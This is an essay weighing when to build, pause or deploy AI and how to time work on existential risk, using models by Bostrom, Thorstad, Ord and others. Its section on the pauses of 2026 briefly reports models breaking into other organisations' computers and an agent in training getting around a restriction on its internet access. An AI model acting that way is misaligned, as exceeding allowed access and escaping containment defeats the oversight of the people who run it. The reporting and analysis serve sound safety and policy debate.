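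Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the first AGI exists, when researchers could study the real system and use it in their work. There might be weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months, or a few years, before deploying it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can show how dangerous the system is, he prefers to base the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance.

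### What the calculation leaves out

A 97% chance of human extinction can pass Bostrom's test only because the test gives no weight to future generations. His formula gives a much longer wait for someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival. The relevant risk of waiting is then the existential risk from everything except AI, not the ordinary death rate. Ord's figures for nuclear war and environmental damage imply a background risk of about 0.003% a year. If we use that for m₀ and zero for m₁, and the danger from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 70 years instead of nine. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, it is about 38 years. Safety research is unlikely to keep cutting the danger at the same rate for that long, so these figures are not serious advice. But they show that the case for a short wait comes mostly from counting ordinary deaths.

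Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds, and says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. The advice could change even for people alive today, because they would have time to wait much longer if medicine greatly slowed ageing without superintelligence.

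In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He worries that policymakers will act on the advice to hurry, while Bostrom can answer any criticism by saying he was only working out what one moral perspective implies. Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss.

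The objection about preferences is the most damaging, because it applies even if only people alive today count. Many of them want humanity to continue after they die, and a calculation in years of life leaves that out. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but he counts only living relatives, and he thinks old people's concern for the young and young people's concern for the old roughly cancel out. The demand for consent is a problem for both sides, because delay also imposes a risk on people who may not have agreed to it, especially those too old or ill to benefit from a later launch.

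### How much risk is wealth worth?

In a 2024 paper, Jones considered a planner who can use AI to speed up economic growth but faces a constant yearly risk of extinction while doing so. Bostrom reports that how long the planner would run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which γ measures in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth four times a person's annual consumption, the ratio Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present. If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would make each year of life only 25% more valuable, so the planner would accept at most a 20% chance of extinction to get it. If γ is 1, the value of wealth has no upper limit. The planner would accept up to a 63% chance of extinction to make everyone 1,000 times richer, and an even higher chance for greater wealth.

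According to *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article that is otherwise enthusiastic about speed, Jones concludes that we should be very cautious about pursuing AI only for its economic benefits. He would accept more risk if AI could lengthen people's lives. Bostrom's limits are so high because longer lives are also the main benefit in his calculation.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a more cautious conclusion. With the degree of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner in their model might refuse to develop AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task unless the extinction risk were zero. The planner could accept some risk only if the value of extra consumption had no limit, and even then would spend heavily on safety. The paper leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the danger.

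Models of this kind can support either speed or caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains that in Jones's 2016 model and an early version of Aschenbrenner's, a society moves its inventors from ordinary technology to safety technology as it gets richer, even though this slows growth. Aschenbrenner took this as a reason to get rich sooner, but it also implies that an already rich society should give more weight to safety than to further growth, other things being equal.

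### Companies in a race

A planner can choose the best speed for everyone, but AI companies choose their own speeds while competing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more resources into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but it has less left to make the system safe.

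If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a certain market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. They may do this because each firm expects a rival to build AGI if it doesn't. Suppose winning is worth −5 to a firm on average, because of the danger, and losing is worth −10, because the danger is the same and the rival gets the profits. Every firm would then race, although all of them would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0.

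In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit to caution, and a cautious public project could each help in some circumstances.

This is a serious problem for applying Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument to AI, because they assume good policy. If governments let companies race ahead by neglecting safety, that would be a severe policy failure.

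### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

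OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. The company suspended all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

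These pauses were meant to give the companies time to fix particular weaknesses in how they contained and monitored their models. Such fixes can help a lot, because training a model in an environment it can escape from is dangerous however good alignment research is. But the pauses were too short to do much about the danger from superintelligence. McAleese guesses that safety research lowers that danger by about one percentage point a year, so two weeks of it would lower the danger by about 0.04 points.

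In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a broader slowdown. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. This was a notable change of position for Amodei, since Häggström had criticised one of his earlier essays for insisting that pushing ahead was the only option.

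Admitting evaluators does not itself slow progress, though it could help companies and governments decide when to slow down. Coordinating the pace would affect progress more directly, but rivals would have to agree. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

### Rivals and enforcement

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the company can pause only while its lead lasts, and he thinks current leads are a few months at most. Anthropic has adopted similar reasoning. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*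 (2026).

A company that pauses alone can make the outcome worse. Suppose five companies are equally likely to build the first dangerous system. The most careful company's system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and any other company's would have a 15% chance. The overall chance of catastrophe from the first system is then 13%. If the careful company drops out, that chance rises to 15%, and the first system arrives only slightly later. The pause would do more good if it persuaded the others to stop as well, or if the company used the time to develop safety methods that they all adopted.

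A government could make all its companies pause but might exempt military projects, and the work would then move to places with less outside scrutiny. An international ban would avoid this if it covered everyone and inspectors could verify it. It would have to be strictly enforced, because research would otherwise continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries, but the authority that enforced it might become the start of a permanent world dictatorship.

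Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban, since there will always be some reason to wait a little longer. On his assumptions, a ban would do great harm, because people would keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured. It would matter for humanity's long-run survival mainly if other dangers remain high and superintelligence is the best way to reduce them.

He thinks a more limited agreement might be practical. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to arrive, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. But chips and algorithms might continue to improve during the pause. When training resumed, AI could advance faster than it would have without the pause, and people would have had less experience with weaker systems.

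## How urgent is action now, and what kind of action fits our position?

Thorstad argues that a high estimate of existential risk doesn't by itself show that reducing the risk matters more than almost anything else, though many people who think the risk is high conclude that it does. A high estimate can even weaken the case, because if every century is very dangerous, getting humanity through this one only exposes it to the danger of the next. The value of reducing risk now depends on how high the risk will be in later centuries. Even if that value is high, saving resources for later might be better, depending mainly on when the danger will peak.

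### What a cut in this century's risk is worth

Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

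Suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century then rises by f × r. If humanity survives it, the future will last 1/r centuries on average, counting this one. The cut is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv.

A 10% cut in risk is worth a tenth of a century whether it lowers the risk from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. The first cut removes ten times as much risk, but the future it saves is only a tenth as long.

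Ord accepts this result. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he says that on this model reducing existential risk is "important, but not overwhelmingly so". A tenth of a century is still worth ten years of everything good in everyone's lives. But that is far less than the value claimed by some longtermists, who think that the most important effects of our actions are those on the far future. Thorstad notes that on this model, cutting this century's risk by one trillionth may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

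Assuming that the future will be more valuable does little to strengthen pessimists' case for reducing risk. If the Nth century were worth N times as much as this one, a 10% cut in risk would be worth half a century at a risk of 20%, but 50 centuries at a risk of 0.2%. The assumption strengthens optimists' case more because they think humanity is more likely to reach the most valuable centuries.

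The result also depends on measuring cuts as fractions of the existing risk. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. Ord guesses that halving a risk is about equally hard whatever its size, except when catastrophe is almost certain. His interviewer Arden Koehler suggested that a very high risk might be easier to halve, because it could come from an obvious, correctable mistake.

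The time of perils hypothesis makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. A 10% cut in this century's risk adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then gets this century, and has an 80% chance of also getting the next one and an average of 999 more. The cut is worth

0.02 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 × 999) = 16.02 centuries,

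or 160 times as much as with a constant risk. Thorstad's working paper gives 16 centuries for this case in a table but 160 in the text. The table is right, and 160 would be correct if the later risk were 0.01%.

The table shows the value, in centuries, of the same 10% cut for other lengths of the perilous period and other levels of later risk.

| Risk per century after the perilous period | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
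|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 0.1 |

If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, later risk hardly matters, because humanity will almost certainly not survive to face it. If the period is short, the common belief that greater danger makes prevention more important is right. When two perilous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth about 16 centuries if the risk in the perilous centuries is 20%, but only about 2 if it is 2%.

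### Do we need to bet on a long future?

Nobody knows whether the risk will fall, so we should weight these values by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the two-century time of perils and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20%. A 10% cut is then worth about 1.7 centuries on average, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Robert Wiblin made a similar point to Ord, that if the risk is bound to keep rising, little of the future can be saved, so it makes sense to plan mainly for the possibility that the risk falls.

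This reasoning becomes less comfortable when the probabilities are very small. Rethink Priorities list 18 premises that may be needed to show that AI will end the time of perils and that reducing existential risk is therefore overwhelmingly valuable. One is that an aligned AI could solve the other existential risks, and another is that the long future it made possible would be good. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be about 2%. That is probably too low, because the premises are related and Rethink Priorities don't claim that every one is necessary. But they think a low probability is reasonable, and that anyone relying only on this argument would have to be comfortable acting on chances below 1%.

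Some philosophers dislike this because tiny chances of enormous value can end up determining what we should do. They call theories with this implication fanatical. Suppose the later risk were one in a million per century. The 10% cut would then be worth about 16,000 centuries. Even a 1% chance that later risk will be this low would add 160 centuries to the average, which would outweigh almost everything else a person might do.

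The interests of people alive today can justify a lot of work on existential risk without any bet on the far future. On Shulman and Thornley's estimate, $400 billion of well-chosen spending would cut the next decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that would prevent 8 million deaths on average, at $50,000 each. Even if the estimate is several times too optimistic, the spending would still look good by the standards of rich countries. This argument also doesn't depend on whether extinction would be a tragedy for the species as well as for its members. *If Now Isn’t the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari's review of *The Precipice*, reports that the philosopher James Lenman doubts it would be a tragedy for the species. He argues that extinction is not like the death of a child, because if humanity ended tomorrow,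 today would turn out to have been its old age.

Protecting people alive today is reason enough to buy the cheapest and most effective safeguards, but the case for putting existential risk ahead of every other cause also depends on the value of the long-term future.

### Is this the most influential time in history?

Reducing the risk could be extremely valuable without being urgent. In the example with two perilous centuries, a 10% cut in the *second* century's risk is also worth about 16 centuries. If people in the next century could achieve that cut much more cheaply, saving money for them might be better.

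Parfit and Ord think the present is decisive because humanity has only recently become able to destroy itself and may soon learn to avoid doing so. MacAskill disagrees. He measures how influential a time is by the expected good of spending a unit of resources directly then, rather than investing it. Investing includes both financial investment and recruiting more people who want to help others impartially. If later generations will have more influence, people who care about the long run have a reason to invest now.

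In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) reports his impression that many longtermists he knew would give a chance of over 30% that this is the most influential century ever. He thinks the chance should be tiny before we consider any evidence about our own time. If humanity settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each as live on Earth, a trillion trillion people could be yet to come. He thinks we should start by reasoning as if we were a random sample of them, which would make our chance of being among the million most influential one in a million trillion.

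Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's claim is different from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's claim assumes a vast future population. If we learned that we were at the hinge in MacAskill's sense, we would know that humanity would survive for a very long time, so there would be no need to prevent extinction now.

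If we instead assume only that the future population is vast *on average*, the chance of being the most influential is no longer tiny. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is humanity's last century and a 90% chance that there will be a million centuries, counting this one. If this is the last century, it is certain to be the most influential one left, so its overall chance of being the most influential still to come is just over 10%. Dividing one by the average number of centuries, about 900,000, would wrongly give a chance of one in 900,000. In Mogensen's notation, with N for the number of people or periods, the right quantity is 𝔼(1/N), the average of 1/N, not 1/𝔼(N).

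MacAskill's sampling assumption also underlies the Carter–Leslie doomsday argument. Anyone who uses the assumption to deny that we are special should therefore expect a shorter future, and the shorter the future, the less surprising it is to live at a decisive time.

Ord reaches a higher starting probability. He told Wiblin and his colleagues that some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct or reaches existential security this century, it can't do so in a later one. The probability should therefore decline over time instead of being spread evenly over a million centuries. Using a prior similar to Laplace's rule, and counting people instead of years, Ord gets about one in 20, because roughly 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Someone who gave Ord's approach a 10% chance of being right, and MacAskill's 90%, would still end up with about one in 200.

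Laplace's rule has serious problems, as the estimates from the nuclear age showed. Ord admits another one here, which is that his prior makes it almost certain that the most influential time was long ago, and he doesn't believe that. He suggests that early humans had too little power to affect the future much, but concedes that adding this makes the model look a little rigged.

MacAskill's other argument is that influence has been growing. A well-educated European in 1600 knew little science, could not have guessed how long the future might be, and held moral views we now find badly wrong. MacAskill thinks we are better placed to do good than people were even in 1920 or 1970. If knowledge keeps improving, our descendants should be better placed still.

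Mogensen replies that MacAskill mainly shows that *we* are more influential than earlier people, and gives little reason to think influence was already rising before us. It is also odd to say that people in 1600 had less influence over history than we do, when everything they did helped to shape our world. MacAskill can avoid this by classing much of what they did as investment. But he seems to count lasting changes in values as direct spending and recruiting altruists as investment, and Mogensen can't find a principle behind the distinction. If anything done for the sake of the distant future counts as investment, then everything longtermists do as longtermists is investment.

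Someone who pays to train safety researchers in 2026 is spending money now, but most of the benefit may come in 2040. They can decide whether that is worthwhile without knowing whether ours is the most influential century ever, by comparing what the money would do now with what it could do later, after it has grown and people know more.

### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained why some kinds of work are worth more when done early and others when done late. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, which means that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find out that another danger was more serious, that a different approach was needed, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Ord thought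 that specific research done at the time could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work gain from an early start. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early means less effort is wasted. The sooner people are trained and better organised, the longer the work benefits. Money can grow, and so can the number of people working on a problem. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though growing too fast could dilute a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

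Some research also has to happen in sequence, just as builders can't start the tenth floor before they finish the ninth. Hiring ten times as many people near the end won't make up for starting too late. Ord was least sure about this reason, because examples from business suggested that such delays were usually no more than a couple of years.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly setting a direction and building general resources, such as money, skills and political influence, then do more research on specific dangers. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was real or help persuade other scientists to take it seriously.

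On that schedule, the decade for building general resources ended in 2024. Ord relied on a survey of AI experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. Some forecasts are now much earlier. Researchers can also study AI systems that already behave in worrying ways, so they are less nearsighted about AI than they were in 2014. His reasons for waiting still apply to dangers that nobody has yet identified, where general resources are almost the only useful thing anyone can provide.

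### Saving money before an uncertain peak

Money saved for a transition is useful only if people can spend it before the transition happens. Suppose a donor's savings earn 5% a year after inflation but become worthless for preventing an AI catastrophe once transformative AI arrives. Saving for another year is then worthwhile only if the chance that transformative AI arrives during that year is below about 5%, ignoring any other change in what the money can buy.

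Ord reports in *Broad Timelines* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date in early 2026 for AI as good as top experts at almost every mental task was 2030. Ord's own median was 2038, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. These forecasts are for different events, but they show how much the date matters. The table converts each forecast into a constant yearly chance of the event and shows how much useful money a donor would have, on average, after saving $100 for ten years.

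| Forecast | Chance of arrival per year | Chance the money is still useful after 10 years | Average useful money from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 2030 | 16% | 18% | $29 |
| Median 2038 | 5.6% | 56% | $91 |
| 40% chance by 2050 | 2.1% | 81% | $132 |

Saving for ten years wastes most of the money if Kokotajlo's date is right, but is better than spending now if the last forecast is right. Ord's date is close to the break-even point, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If better knowledge made each dollar do 50% more good after ten years, the $91 would do as much good as $137 spent today.

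The calculation treats money as the only thing to save. A donor who thinks transformative AI is about twelve years away could spend now on training people. Their capacity to help may grow faster than an investment fund, and training them now also reduces the danger if AI arrives early. The calculation also applies differently to state risks. A fund for preventing nuclear war has no date after which it becomes useless, but every year of waiting is another year at the full level of risk.

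### Matching actions to the curve

Reducing a state risk lowers the curve straight away, and the benefit builds up for as long as the danger would have lasted. Suppose existing weapons pose an existential risk of 0.02% a year. Halving that now would prevent 0.05 percentage points of risk over five years and 0.5 points over fifty. Countries could reduce the risk by restoring limits on nuclear forces or by storing more warheads separately from their missiles. If superhuman AI arrives in five years and settles humanity's fate, for better or worse, the benefit will have little time to build up.

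But easing tension between countries may matter more than these figures suggest. Ord put the direct existential risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000 over a century, but thought great-power war effectively contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk. War can make other dangers worse. For example, governments at war would probably be less willing to slow down a dangerous AI project or let foreigners inspect it. So preventing war is valuable even if timelines are short.

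Preparing for a transition shrinks the spike in the risk curve by the same amount whenever the transition comes, as long as the preparations are ready in time. If transformative AI has a median arrival date of 2038 and a constant yearly chance of arriving, a safeguard that takes two years to develop has an 89% chance of being ready first, and one that takes eight years has a 63% chance. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2030 should therefore prefer measures that are nearly ready, such as stronger containment of models and inspections by outside evaluators, over founding a new field of research.

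A delay moves the spike in risk to a later date. If an agreement delayed AI by two years while safety work continued, the eight-year safeguard would have a 71% chance of being ready instead of 63%. Without that work, the delay would only add two years of state risk.

Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe becomes an existential one. Being able to grow food without much sunlight, for example, would help after a nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption. If better preparation halved the chance that survivors never recover, it would halve the existential risk from failed recovery, no matter how the disaster started. Resilience is also one of the few protections that could work against a danger nobody has thought of. It would help much less against a hostile superintelligence, which would still be there when people tried to rebuild.

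Institutions that keep existential risk low after the perilous period have the largest potential effect, because they reduce the risk in every later century. If the risk is 20% in each of two perilous centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, humanity can expect about 640 more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would add 160, while lowering the later risk from 0.1% to 0.01% would add about 5,800. But most of the work on these institutions can wait, because people who survive the perilous period can build them with more knowledge than we have. The urgent part is to avoid arrangements that they couldn't undo, such as a permanent dictatorship set up with the help of AI. Thorstad also doubts that anything founded today will still be reducing risk in the distant future, so it would be unwise to credit present work with all 5,800 centuries.

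| Kind of action | Effect on the curve | If AI's peak is a few years away | If it is decades away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing state risks | Lowers the present level | Small direct benefit, larger if it prevents a war during the transition | Benefit builds up every year |
| Preparing for a transition | Makes the spike smaller | Measures that are nearly ready | Also basic research and new fields |
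| Buying time | Moves the spike later | Valuable if safety work continues | Time to negotiate and test an agreement |
| Building resilience | Turns fewer disasters into existential ones | Helps with war and pandemics, hardly with hostile AI | The same, with time to do much more |
| Building lasting institutions | Keeps the later level low | Mainly preventing irreversible mistakes | Time to try them out and correct them |

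For someone unsure how much time humanity has, the safest choices are those that start working soon and stay useful. Cleaner indoor air, early detection of new viruses, better communication between nuclear powers, and skilled people who can move between problems all qualify.

Measures designed around today's companies and officials are less likely to last. Ord notes that by 2035 the leading AI companies and the American government could be different, and China's chip industry could no longer need Western technology. A method of inspecting any large data centre would survive those changes better than a private understanding with one chief executive. He also warns that people who publicly stake everything on an early date may lose their influence if it passes quietly.

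### When warnings make people impatient

Most of these measures cost money now and bring benefits later, and frightening people about extinction may make them less willing to pay. *The Paradox of Doom* gives a precise version of this worry. Suppose people care about their descendants as much as themselves, the population is constant, and they discount the future only because people may not be there to enjoy it. Their yearly discount rate is then the extinction risk they *believe* they face. A benefit due in 30 years is worth 97% of the same benefit today if they think the risk is 0.1% a year, but only 55% if they come to think it is 2%.

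This effect is a theoretical result, not an observation of how people react to warnings, and it weakens the case for only some kinds of prevention. Higher risk shortens the expected future, but it also leaves more risk to remove. In the Ord–Adamczewski model, these two effects cancel out when a measure removes a fixed fraction of the risk. Pessimism weakens the case for measures that remove a fixed number of percentage points, or whose benefits come much later.

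*The Paradox of Doom* makes an exception for cases where people believe that a particular measure will work. They can then approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time, so they don't become more impatient. A warning is therefore more likely to help if it comes with a specific plan. The paper also recommends binding agreements, such as enforced weapons treaties and international coordination on AI safety, because these can lead people to make more farsighted collective decisions than they otherwise would.

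### Dividing the effort

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises planning for the whole range of plausible dates for transformative AI. His own 80% interval ran from three years to a hundred. He thinks officials may be tempted to choose whichever date suits them, since the experts can't rule it out. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear up is no better, because by then there may be time only for crude emergency measures.

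Planning for the whole range doesn't mean dividing money in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the risk from AI peaks within five years and a 70% chance that it peaks later. Spending the whole budget on quick measures would lower existential risk by 1 percentage point if the peak is early and do nothing if it is late. Spending it all on slow measures would lower the risk by the same amount if the peak is late and do nothing if it is early. With either kind of spending, four times as much money does only twice as much good.

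| Case | Quick measures | Slow measures | Measures that work at either date | Average cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16% of the budget | 84% | Not available | 0.76 points |
| Quick measures are twice as effective | 42% | 58% | Not available | 0.92 points |
| The same, with a third option worth 0.8 points at either date | 24% | 33% | 43% | 1.22 points |

Spending everything on the more likely case would lower the risk by only 0.70 points on average. In the second row, 42% of the money should go toward an early peak, although the chance of one is only 30%. Ord calls this hedging and thinks it makes sense because the world would be least prepared for an early peak. In the third row, the largest share goes to measures that work at either date, even though they are never the most effective choice if the date is known.

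These shares are for everyone's combined spending, which nobody controls. Maheshwari doubts that we can treat humanity as a single agent, since it has no procedure for making decisions as a group. Each government or donor therefore has to consider what others are already doing. Ord strongly recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for early AI, but he thinks professionals who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than hedging. If they were putting 70% of their money into quick measures when the best share was 42%, the next donation should go to something slower, even if the donor agrees with them about the dates.
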